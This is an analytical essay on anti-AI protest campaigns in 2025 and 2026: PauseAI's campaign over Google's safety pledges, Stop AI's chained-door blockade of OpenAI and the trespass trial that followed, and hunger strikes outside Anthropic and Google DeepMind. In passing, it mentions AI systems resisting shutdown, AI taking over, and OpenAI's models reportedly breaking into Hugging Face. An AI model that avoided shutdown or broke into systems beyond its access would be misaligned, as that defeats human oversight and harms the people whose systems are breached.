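The second protest was over Google's breach of the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies had signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes two of the commitments. In the first, the companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the second, they promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the testing.

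On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone without publishing anything about safety tests. Its head of product said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". On 9 April the company would not tell *Fortune* whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had examined it. Google published a six-page report on 16 April that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April it added that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them.

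PauseAI accused Google of breaking the first promise in spirit and the second outright. The second accusation is stronger, because Google had promised to explain how governments are involved and then refused to say whether they were. On the first, Google maintained that it had tested the model before release, and the promise, as PauseAI quotes it, sets no deadline for a report.

On 30 June 2025, PauseAI campaigners staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's offices in King's Cross, London. The sign-up page, *The Google DeepMind Protest*, had 100 names beforehand, and the organisers expected more. Afterwards they called it their biggest protest so far. Two years earlier, a PauseAI protest in the same neighbourhood had consisted of two men.

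PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three demands. Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release. It should commit to a timetable for safety reports on future models. And it should name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* quotes Louis Bergman, a protester who had flown in from Philadelphia, telling Loubser that things would turn out "bad as in kill you and your kids". Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, thought that if anyone built such a system, everybody would very probably die. The organiser, Ella Hughes, also talked about law graduates who could not find work.

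PauseAI openly explained why it responded to fears like Bergman's with only a request for a timetable. The group acknowledged that current models could not cause mass destruction, but argued that a company that ignores small promises while the risk is low will not keep large ones later, when competition is fiercer. The narrow demand was also practical because Google could meet it without stopping any research, and politicians could support it without believing that anyone was going to die.

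At first, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Loubser only that the company was developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society" and would keep providing information. PauseAI UK then wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis, and by the end of August, 60 British lawmakers had signed it. Lord Browne of Ladyton was among them, and PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) also lists Baroness Chakrabarti and Sir Desmond Swayne, who are far apart politically. Google DeepMind told Nolan that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK institute had been among the testers.

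Google gave *Time* more detail. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* names three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and confirms that the UK institute received the model only after its release. Google had withheld this information in April. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI cannot show that its campaign led to the early access, but the campaign did get Google to answer a question it had not answered when a journalist asked.

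### Should people who fear AI protest at all?

Many people who share PauseAI's fear have stayed away from its protests. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) complains that almost no major AI safety organisation had worked on activism or coalitions, and that until recently PauseAI was the only exception its author knew of. The other organisations mostly did technical research or talked to officials in private.

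Elmore came from the same circle. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says she learned about the subject during ten years in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She wanted "an indefinite global pause" and saw public pressure as the legitimate way to get one. She told Goldman that her demonstration and meetings in Washington were "democratic change through democratic means". She also tells people who work for AI companies that they are doing wrong. A colleague defended this by saying that new recruits otherwise hear only praise.

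Da Rui and Fournes explain in more detail how protest might work. They argue that a politician can hear an expert briefing, believe it and still do nothing because no voter has ever raised the subject. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. One case does not prove much, but it is consistent with what a politician's office told a volunteer in Australia, that no constituent had ever mentioned AI.

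Joseph Miller, a British organiser, thought it was worth protesting early to build a movement before it was needed, though he did not expect the next model to kill anyone. In a 2024 debate he put the chance that GPT-5 would cause extinction at about 1 in 10,000, and said he could accept that risk for the sake of AI's benefits if a pause followed. Another participant multiplied this by the eight billion people alive to get 800,000 expected deaths, the same kind of calculation that nick012000 had put to Goertzel.

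Some critics thought street protest would discredit the cause. A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* accused the group of copying the climate movement without a similar scientific consensus behind it. The contributor argued that blocking an office over AGI would only make people look like a "doomsayer caricature", and compared it to a climate protest in the mid-nineteenth century. But PauseAI does not block offices, and the comparison has weakened since the heads of two leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Experts still disagree, though, about whether AGI would kill everyone.

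Others feared what would happen if the protests drew a crowd. One of Miller's opponents argued that mass movements handle complicated technical questions badly, citing environmentalists, who had done great good but had also fought nuclear power. Miller replied by citing the abolitionists and the suffragettes. He added that careful reports about pandemics had changed very little before Covid, and that "pause" is too simple a demand to become distorted.

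In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a participant relayed a darker version of this worry, that skilled political operators might take over the movement's support and AI companies might then run a regulator that banned their competitors' research and permitted their own. A PauseAI representative replied that a precise demand and a firm structure would make that difficult, and that committed volunteers would stay alert because they "relentlessly remember their kids' lives are at stake".

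There is some evidence that the movement's message drifts. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who joined were much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. A participant in the 2026 London march who favoured working with other groups was disappointed that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. The participant also disputed PauseAI's claim that people worried about present-day harms had come round to supporting a pause at the meeting after the march. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march, and nobody at the meeting seemed to change their mind.

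PauseAI also has a weak reputation among its natural allies. One French supporter, who thought the group well worth funding, noticed that far more people had signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence than had ever backed PauseAI. Fournes blamed PauseAI's smaller budget, and said that scientists such as Bengio kept their distance to protect a middle position. Elmore's manner has further hurt the group's reputation. An AI safety worker complained that she had likened him to a supporter of slavery after he went to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. A reader who then read through her posts found them mostly useful, because she made people ask whether they were complicit.

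A would-be donor was concerned that the international group has no chapters in the United States or China, where companies are building the most advanced AI. He guessed that campaigning in America was about three times as likely to produce a treaty as campaigning in Australia. An Australian volunteer replied that his country trades heavily with China and has good relations with the United States. He had initially put the chance of a pause treaty at 15%, and by 2026 he thought it was higher, though still well below 50%.

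## Blocking OpenAI's doors, and the trial that followed

After leaving PauseAI, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024 to practise civil disobedience. They thought AGI might be only a year or two away and that people should do everything short of violence to stop it. For a time the group's members shared a house in West Oakland, across the bay from OpenAI.

Reichstadter had owned a jewellery business in Florida. California Insider says he moved to San Francisco in 2022, but Morgan's date of 2024 fits better, because he moved after meeting Kirchner through PauseAI, which did not exist until 2023. He left two teenage children in Miami, and told KQED that he was away from them because he wanted to guarantee them a future. Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* quotes him saying outside the courthouse that he would do whatever it took, without violence, because his children's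 lives were at stake.

Kirchner, a former electrical technician and neuroscience student in his twenties, moved from Seattle. Wynd Kaufmyn, the third defendant in the case that followed, had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years and protested for decades, including against nuclear weapons. She met the two men at a demonstration for Palestine and started going to Stop AI's meetings. She said she learned there that every human life was at stake and that the danger was much closer than people would think.

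### What Stop AI demands

In a written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI, which it defines as any model at least as capable as GPT-4. Unlike PauseAI, it also wants the existing models destroyed, starting with every neural network trained with more than 10^25 operations, the limit PauseAI proposes for training.

Because training methods keep improving, the group wants to lower this limit to 10^12 operations, which is ten trillion times stricter. It compares the new limit to the computing power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This seems to be a mistake, because Watson was rated in operations per second, while a training limit applies to the total number of operations. An ordinary laptop performs 10^12 operations within seconds, so the limit would outlaw nearly every neural network in use, including those that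 translate text or read X-rays. The group would allow such systems to be phased out but prefers to do it quickly, arguing that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

Stop AI also wants governments to:

- disband companies that exist only to build general-purpose AI;
- track computer hardware in the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons;
- ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and destroy what already exists;
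- let the members of a profession vote to keep AI out of their work;
- set up a US federal agency to protect the public from AI, staffed by experts who do not profit from it.

This agency's members would also have to believe already that controlling AGI is impossible. The ban would therefore have no way to end, even if researchers found a working method of control, because the people judging the method would have been required to believe that none could exist.

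Stop AI justifies blocking doors by citing research by Erica Chenoweth, who found that peaceful campaigns to overthrow a government very often succeed once 3.5% of the population takes part, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. The research was about tyrannies, and Stop AI applies it to the United States by calling the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. The group also cites the example of Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads, and credits it with ending new oil and gas licences in the UK. But the Labour Party had put that policy in its manifesto before it won the 2024 election, and many others had campaigned for it.

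According to the proposal, a small group could even "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. One organiser expected a blockade only to be a nuisance to OpenAI and attract attention, and thought that stopping AI would need many other communities.

### A chain and a padlock

Stop AI announced its first blockade for noon on 21 October 2024, at the gate of an OpenAI office on Florida Street. The protesters planned to return after every arrest until a judge kept them in custody, and then to plead necessity at trial. They hoped an acquittal might leave them free to keep blocking AI companies' doors, but one jury's verdict does not bind the next jury.

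The blockade that led to Kaufmyn's conviction took place on 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the protesters were going to lock the doors, and that a company should not exist if it was trying to build something "that they admit could kill us all". Reichstadter locked the front door's handles together with a steel chain, and he, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front.

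OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026), officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain. KQED's reporter at the scene noted that it was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade could have kept very few people from working.

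### The necessity defence

The necessity defence is the legal claim that an offence was justified because it was meant to prevent a greater and imminent harm. Reichstadter made this claim at the door before he locked it. He said "we have a right to protect the ones we love" and to protect their own lives, and he spoke of a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat by nonviolent action.

California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove six things, each of them more likely than not:

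1. The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to himself, herself or someone else.
2. The defendant had no adequate legal alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed this too, in the same circumstances.
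6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A judge does not have to put the defence to the jury unless there is substantial evidence for every one of these.

The law makes no distinction here between fear for oneself, for one's children and for strangers, but Reichstadter's family is evidence of his sincerity. A father who moves across the country from his teenage children and is willing to go to jail very probably believes what he says. The defendants also did not contribute to the danger, since they were not building AGI. A chained door could be dangerous in a fire, but on a Saturday at a closed office the risk was small, and it was tiny compared with the death of everyone. The defendants' difficulty is with the other three requirements.

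For the **emergency** requirement, the harm has to be close at hand. The usual examples are a driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital and a hiker who breaks into a cabin during a blizzard, both of whom have minutes or hours to act. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants believed in "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Stop AI was more tentative in a 2025 press release, saying that the danger "might well be imminent" and citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 50% chance that AI would try to take over within five to twenty years. That estimate is alarming, but it leaves a long time to try something else.

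The defendants' best answer is that the last chance to act may come well before the harm. If nobody can switch off a superintelligence, people have to act before anyone builds one. Reichstadter compared the situation to being pushed towards a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". I think this is a good argument for acting early, and it deserves some legal weight because courts require imminence mainly to ensure that no other remedy was available in time. But the defendants would have had to show that the last chance was near in February 2025, and Reichstadter himself said nobody knew.

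**Legal alternatives.** Police at the scene offered the protesters a lawful spot a few feet away, and PauseAI had been protesting lawfully for almost two years. Kaufmyn could argue that these alternatives were inadequate because none had produced a pause, but federal judges have rejected that argument. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), about protesters who disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American policy in El Salvador, an appeals court held that people can always petition Congress, and that this counts as an alternative however unlikely Congress is to agree. The court also refused the necessity defence to anyone who, to oppose a government policy, breaks a law they do not object to, such as the law against trespass.

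*Schoon* does not bind California's state courts, and Stop AI was opposing a company as well as a policy. But Kaufmyn's later plans strengthen the argument about alternatives. After she was sentenced, she said that Stop AI was turning to the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She especially hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors. She had known him for years before she sat down in front of OpenAI's door, and he had once come to her divorce party.

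It is also unclear how the chain was supposed to prevent anything, since OpenAI trains its models in data centres, which kept running. Reichstadter counted it as a success that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world". Attention might eventually lead to a ban, but only by persuading voters and legislators, and people can seek attention legally.

**Reasonable belief.** The defendants had fairly good evidence that their belief was reasonable. They could quote Altman's "lights out for all of us", Hinton's warnings and the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Their numbers were less reliable. The 2025 press release reports that 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of extinction from AGI at 19%. That figure was the mean answer to one survey question, which also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%.

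Before the first blockade, Stop AI had put the risk above 99%. An organiser defended the figure by arguing that failures would accumulate over a long enough period until one was lethal. Almost any risk passes 99% on that reasoning. A danger of one in a thousand each year reaches 99% after about 4,600 years, and nobody would call it an emergency. One reader warned the group that people would compare its figure with what experts thought and dismiss Stop AI.

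OpenAI has taken different positions at different times on whether fear of AI is reasonable. When Elon Musk sued the company and called Stuart Russell as an expert, its lawyers described Russell as a "prominent AI doomer" and his views as "speculative" and "alarmist". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out that Altman had signed the extinction statement himself. A jury could reasonably conclude from all this that the risk was real, but concluding that chaining a door was necessary to prevent it would be a much bigger step.

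A further difficulty for the defence is that building AGI is legal. California courts have refused the defence to people who blocked abortion clinics, because patients had a constitutional right to abortion and a court therefore could not treat it as an evil. AI companies have no comparable right to build AGI, but a judge might still think that legislators should decide whether building it is an evil.

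Climate activists have used the same defence, or similar ones, with mixed results. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six people who had climbed and painted a power station's chimney, after they argued that they were protecting property from climate change. In 2016 a judge in Washington State heard expert evidence in the trial of five people who had blocked an oil train, then refused to let the jury consider necessity. In 2018 a Boston judge cleared 13 pipeline protesters on grounds of necessity, though prosecutors had by then reduced the charges to civil infractions. English jurors can also acquit on conscience, whatever the judge tells them about the law. Byline Times (2024) reports that Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, escaped prison for holding up a sign that said so outside a climate trial. Climate defendants can show reasonable belief more easily than Kaufmyn can, because the damage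 has already begun and scientists broadly agree on the cause. They have much the same trouble showing that they had no legal alternative and that an action such as blocking one train would reduce the harm.

### The subpoena

The three defendants admitted that they had blocked OpenAI, and told KQED that they were going to trial to publicise their cause. This is a little odd for civil disobedience, because people who accept the penalty do not usually ask a jury to decide that they deserve none. Kaufmyn sought an acquittal but also said she was willing to accept the consequences.

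The defence wanted Altman as a witness. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office served him with a subpoena to testify while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Stop AI said the trial would be the first in history in which "a jury of normal people" heard about the threat of extinction from AI. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw the subpoena out. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the judge who would preside over the trial, and in December the court quashed the subpoena.

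Kaufmyn still hoped to have the subpoena reissued if the judge allowed a necessity defence. Altman's testimony could have helped her show that her fear was reasonable, but his best-known remarks were already public. It is hard to see what he could have said about the lack of legal alternatives.

### One defendant left

The trial was postponed from November to December and then to the end of January. When a jury heard the case later in 2026, Kaufmyn was the only one of the three on trial. Kirchner had missed the hearing on 21 November, and he disappeared after the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Reichstadter had left Stop AI the previous August after internal disputes, and had fasted outside Anthropic's office in September. Police arrested him again at OpenAI on 4 December, apparently for defying a court order to stay away, and he was still in the county jail without bond the next day.

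He was free again by the day Kaufmyn's trial opened, and spoke at her press conference on the steps of City Hall. Morgan described him as still awaiting trial in February 2026. Reports of Kaufmyn's conviction mention no outcome in his case.

About 20 members, most of them in red, came to that press conference. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there, according to its article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn blamed the low press turnout on short notice, as she had learned only the previous Thursday that she had to appear. She said her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue for the necessity defence. If the judge allowed it, she expected the trial to last about ten days. She faced up to a year in jail and guessed that she would get about 30 days.

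### The verdict

Russell testified for the defence. He had been less free to testify in Musk's lawsuit, which was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a non-profit. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that on 30 April the federal judge in that case barred him from discussing extinction or catastrophe. The danger of AI was a side issue in Musk's lawsuit, but Kaufmyn's defence depended on it.

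The jury still convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the verdict on 9 June 2026.

It is unclear whether the jurors were free to acquit her on grounds of necessity. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) ("First in the World") reports that she failed to persuade them that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that they did weigh the question. Russell's testimony also suggests this, because an AI researcher could add little about who chained a door. But a judge can admit such evidence and still keep the defence from the jury, as happened in the oil-train case, and the prosecutors' announcement does not mention necessity. I lean towards thinking that the jury considered the defence and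 rejected it, but the verdict alone does not show that the jurors were unconvinced by the case for extinction risk. They could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still thought that she should have moved to the sidewalk.

Jenkins called the verdict a rejection of the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her assistant Michael Foley, who prosecuted the case, praised the jurors for keeping to the facts and the law. According to the prosecution, the police had treated the protest fairly, and nobody had stopped Kaufmyn from speaking. The prosecution's case on trespass is strong, but Jenkins did not explain in her announcement how a locked door at a closed office endangered the public.

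Kaufmyn was surprised to lose after Russell's testimony and said the loss made her "disappointed in humans". She thought the wrong person was going to jail. She believed the chief executives knew the dangers and carried on anyway, which she called "unconscionable and reprehensible". That is a serious moral complaint, but a trespass jury can act on it only by acquitting the defendant.

She did win one legal point. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes Mishaan as saying that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, and the California statute on interference exempts constitutionally protected activity, which may be why he dismissed the charge. These protections don't depend on the protester's cause, so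 the dismissal had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous.

### Fourteen days

Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail. She expected to serve seven, because each day served counted as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order.

Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August 2026. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. But Reichstadter had been held in the same county's jail the previous December, so Kaufmyn seems to have been the first to serve a sentence for such a protest.

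Speaking by telephone from jail, she said that AI companies were racing to build systems that would take control and "may kill all of us". She also talked about the war in Gaza, surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. She believed these harms had already begun, so they might have made a better case for an emergency than extinction did. Before the first blockade, an organiser had written that the defence would rely on several kinds of imminent harm. But most of the harms she listed were even less connected to blocking OpenAI's doors than extinction was.

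The prosecution did not deter everyone. On 10 August, four days before Kaufmyn reported to jail, a group of students protesting against AI occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours. Authorities removed 13 of them, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

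## Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2025 and 2026

On 1 September 2025, six months after he chained OpenAI's doors, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices on Howard Street in San Francisco. He set up a folding chair and a signboard without blocking anyone. He gave the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, for a meeting. He wrote that he was fasting "for the sake of my children".

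### September 2025

Reichstadter had eaten his last meal, chicken and pasta, the evening before. After that he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes (salts that the heart and muscles need), according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He was 45 and had fasted before, for 14 days in April 2022, to get the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. On 3 September he posted a statement on X calling on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop at once and repair the harm they had done.

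On 5 September Michaël Trazzi, then 29, began his own fast outside Google DeepMind's building near King's Cross in London. He wanted to support Reichstadter, but the two had not planned it together. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam and joined Trazzi on the third day. Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis because he had decided that the main problem was the companies' race to build human-level systems, which more technical work would not solve. He meant to stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

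All three men published statements saying, in almost the same words, that experts were warning that the race put "our lives and well being at risk", and those of "our loved ones". For Reichstadter, the loved ones were two teenagers in Miami. Trazzi talked more about children people might never have. In Waite (2025), *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, he says that it is hard for people who are 16, 18 or in their twenties to plan on "having kids" or getting a job if they may have to rethink everything.

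By his ninth day Reichstadter's body had begun to burn fat for energy, and he said he was "holding up okay". Trazzi did worse and fasted for about a week. Accounts disagree about when he stopped, but he announced it on X on Thursday 11 September, his seventh day, after he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat. Waite's article, published the same day, describes him as still fasting, but Waite had interviewed him on day four. When a reporter from The San Francisco Standard visited Howard Street the next day, Reichstadter already knew that Trazzi had stopped.

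Sheremet continued his fast in London. On the Saturday, Reichstadter coached him by video call on what to take. He also told Sheremet the story of Abraham, who persuaded God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people could be found there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Sheremet's fast ended before Reichstadter's, which lasted 30 days, as Davis (2026) recalls in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*.

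### A meeting or a promise

Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he thought he had the right to risk other people's lives. On day nine he said that if Amodei would not stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face", as quoted in Wilkins's *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. A few days later he said that he would continue the hunger strike until Amodei agreed to meet him.

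He was on hunger strike to get a conversation with Amodei. He thought Amodei owed him one because Amodei had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and so, by Amodei's own account, was building something that "puts my life at risk, my children's lives". A meeting would have taken about an hour of Amodei's time, though Amodei may have worried that agreeing would encourage more protesters. A supporter on LessWrong had thought Anthropic a better target than OpenAI for this kind of demand, because many of its employees cared about safety and might argue about the man at the entrance, and its leaders seemed much more likely to agree to see him.

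Trazzi made the narrower request that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, state publicly that the company would halt the development of frontier models (the most capable ones) "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so". Remmelt (2025) reposted the full statement in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Trazzi told Waite that he had looked for a step that would make the world better and that Hassabis might take within a couple of weeks. Many people thought he meant that Google should stop work the next day, but he saw the promise as a first move towards a coordinated halt, ideally under an international agreement.

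The San Francisco Standard reported that Reichstadter, too, wanted a halt only if other companies paused. His own statement has no such condition, which was the main difference between the two protests.

### How a conditional pause would work

The companies usually reply that a rival would carry on if they stopped, which is a partly valid objection to Reichstadter's first demand. If Anthropic had closed its laboratories in September 2025, his children would have been in roughly the same danger. Only his second demand, for international negotiations, addressed the danger from rivals.

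Trazzi asked for a conditional promise so that Hassabis could not cite his rivals as a reason to refuse. If Hassabis agreed, the next chief executive would be asked for the same promise and would have one less excuse. Once every company had promised, all of them would have to stop together.

If each company promised to halt once the others had halted, they could all keep that promise without ever stopping, since each could wait for another to move first. Trazzi's original wording avoids this because it requires only that the others *agree* to halt, so every promise takes effect as soon as the last company agrees. In an open letter a few days later, he changed the condition to the other companies in the West and China being willing "to do the same", which could be read either way. Neither version has a starting date, which a serious agreement would need.

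It would also need every company to agree. If six companies each had an 80% chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all six agreed would be about 26%. The real chance is probably higher, since each promise should make the next one easier to give. But a single refusal would still release all the others, and a company not on the list could keep training while the rest paused.

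If companies agreed to pause AI training, someone would have to check that they complied. At a panel on AGI in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. Max Hodak, the founder of a brain-implant company, objected that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *DealBook AGI panel*). This seems exaggerated for the training that leading companies do now. That training requires very large data centres full of specialised chips, so inspectors could watch a limited number of buildings and would not need to watch ordinary people. Hodak's objection would be stronger if better methods allowed someone to train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers.

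Even honest companies might disagree about what they had promised to halt. A company could stop training new models but still have its existing ones search for better training methods, and so leap ahead when the pause ended. Trazzi's phrase, "the development of frontier AI models", arguably covers this research, but a company under pressure would be tempted to read it narrowly. The companies might also face legal trouble for agreeing among themselves to slow down, as a group of chatbot subscribers alleged in an antitrust suit in September 2026.

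Mikhail Samin, a sceptic who argued with Trazzi online during the strike, thought it extremely unlikely that all the other companies would agree unless the US government told them to. He would have preferred Trazzi to ask Hassabis to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Another participant replied that the demand was clever because the other companies would refuse. Google could therefore accept it while giving up almost nothing, and the campaigners would have a major victory to publicise.

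That reply is a large concession. If Hassabis made the promise because he was sure he would never have to keep it, he would have no reason to help bring the condition about. The promise would still have helped people trying to persuade a government, because they could say the companies had already agreed in principle. Samin's demand is addressed directly to the government, and it looks like the better one for anyone who thinks only a government can stop the race. Trazzi's demand had the advantage that Hassabis could meet it by himself in an afternoon.

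### What the companies answered

Anthropic had not responded publicly by mid-September 2025. The invitation to the premiere of Trazzi's documentary about the strikes lists a public response from Google DeepMind among the results, but nothing from Anthropic (Trazzi, in *Documentary Screening At Mox*). Trazzi also reported that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed the open letter on to him, and Trazzi assumed Hassabis had read it.

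Employees were more forthcoming, and several researchers from Google DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk to the two men in London. One part-time researcher came out during Waite's interview because he thought the discussion was important. Many others walked past, looking at the ground. Trazzi said that people from Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony had expressed support in the street, though it is hard to tell how many wanted their employer to stop and how many just felt sorry for a man on hunger strike.

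The chief executives acted the following year, apparently for reasons that had little to do with the strikes. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. He modelled it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Such a body would solve part of Trazzi's problem, since it could tell every American company to slow down at once, and none would have to rely on another's promise. It would have no authority over companies in China, which Trazzi had included in his letter.

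When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He endorsed slowing down in general but did not commit Google DeepMind to halt under any particular condition.

Amodei's position is closer to Trazzi's proposal than to anything Reichstadter asked of him. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on X on 6 December 2026 that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He rated the chances of China joining as "very low", but added "we should try". He thought such a pause could give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI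 pause on one condition*, adds that Amodei wants the pause to be verifiable.

This is a conditional pause between countries instead of companies. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both endorsed Amodei's September essay, which made it harder for him to call his American rivals the obstacle, so he named China instead. Amodei expected a less orderly outcome than a pause, in which democracies would hold China back with security measures and export controls, and the Chinese government would limit its own companies because AI threatened the Communist Party.

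Anthropic also slowed down slightly without waiting for other companies to do the same. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said that Anthropic needed the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company might extend it in January. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, notes that critics suspected the company of also protecting its competitive interests. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. The six-week delay is short, but it suggests that competition leaves a company somewhat more room to slow down than the usual excuse implies.

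### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Elliot Callender, 22, was on the eighth day of a hunger strike outside Amodei's office when Amodei announced the delay. Callender had begun posting daily updates on 23 November 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. He wanted the company to "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and had demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months.

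Sky Parker joined him on the second day for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several more people sat with him around a table set with empty plates.

Reichstadter had wanted a halt or a meeting. Callender published eight conditions and said that he would stop if any one of them came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) gives them all:

1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every one of its products.
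2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the United States.
5. Callender concludes that he could do more good in another way, for example by working on making people smarter.
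6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health falls below limits that he set for himself.

The last four conditions are reasons for Callender to go home, which Anthropic could not negotiate. The health limit among them is a sensible precaution, especially after what happened to Trazzi. The third and fourth conditions are up to governments, and the second would end Anthropic as a business. The warning is therefore the only condition the company could plausibly have met. Callender also asked Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom's office and press for a special session of the legislature on RSI, though this was not one of his eight conditions.

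He wanted Anthropic's warning to explain instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same things, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, to be useful to systems with very different goals. He also wanted it to say how long researchers had been discussing the risk of human extinction, and to direct users to an account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic could hardly call the warning false, because it had told investors something similar in its prospectus. It could also print the warning without agreement from China or anyone else, although a rival that printed no such warning might win some customers. Callender planned to deal with that by taking the same demand to OpenAI next.

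The benefit of the warning is less clear. Someone who reads a warning on a ladder can climb more carefully, but someone who stops using Claude is no safer from AGI. The warning could help only by turning users into voters who wanted the work stopped. Claude has enough users for that, about 250 million according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) ("Activist on third day of hunger strike at Anthropic, demanding a warning about AI risks").

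According to the same second-hand article, Callender had talked to several Anthropic employees and found them sympathetic. Its reporter also thought he hoped to avoid fasting for more than 40 days because he wanted to spare the company bad publicity. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, treated the same remark as a threat. That reading fits Callender's words better, since he said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go that long.

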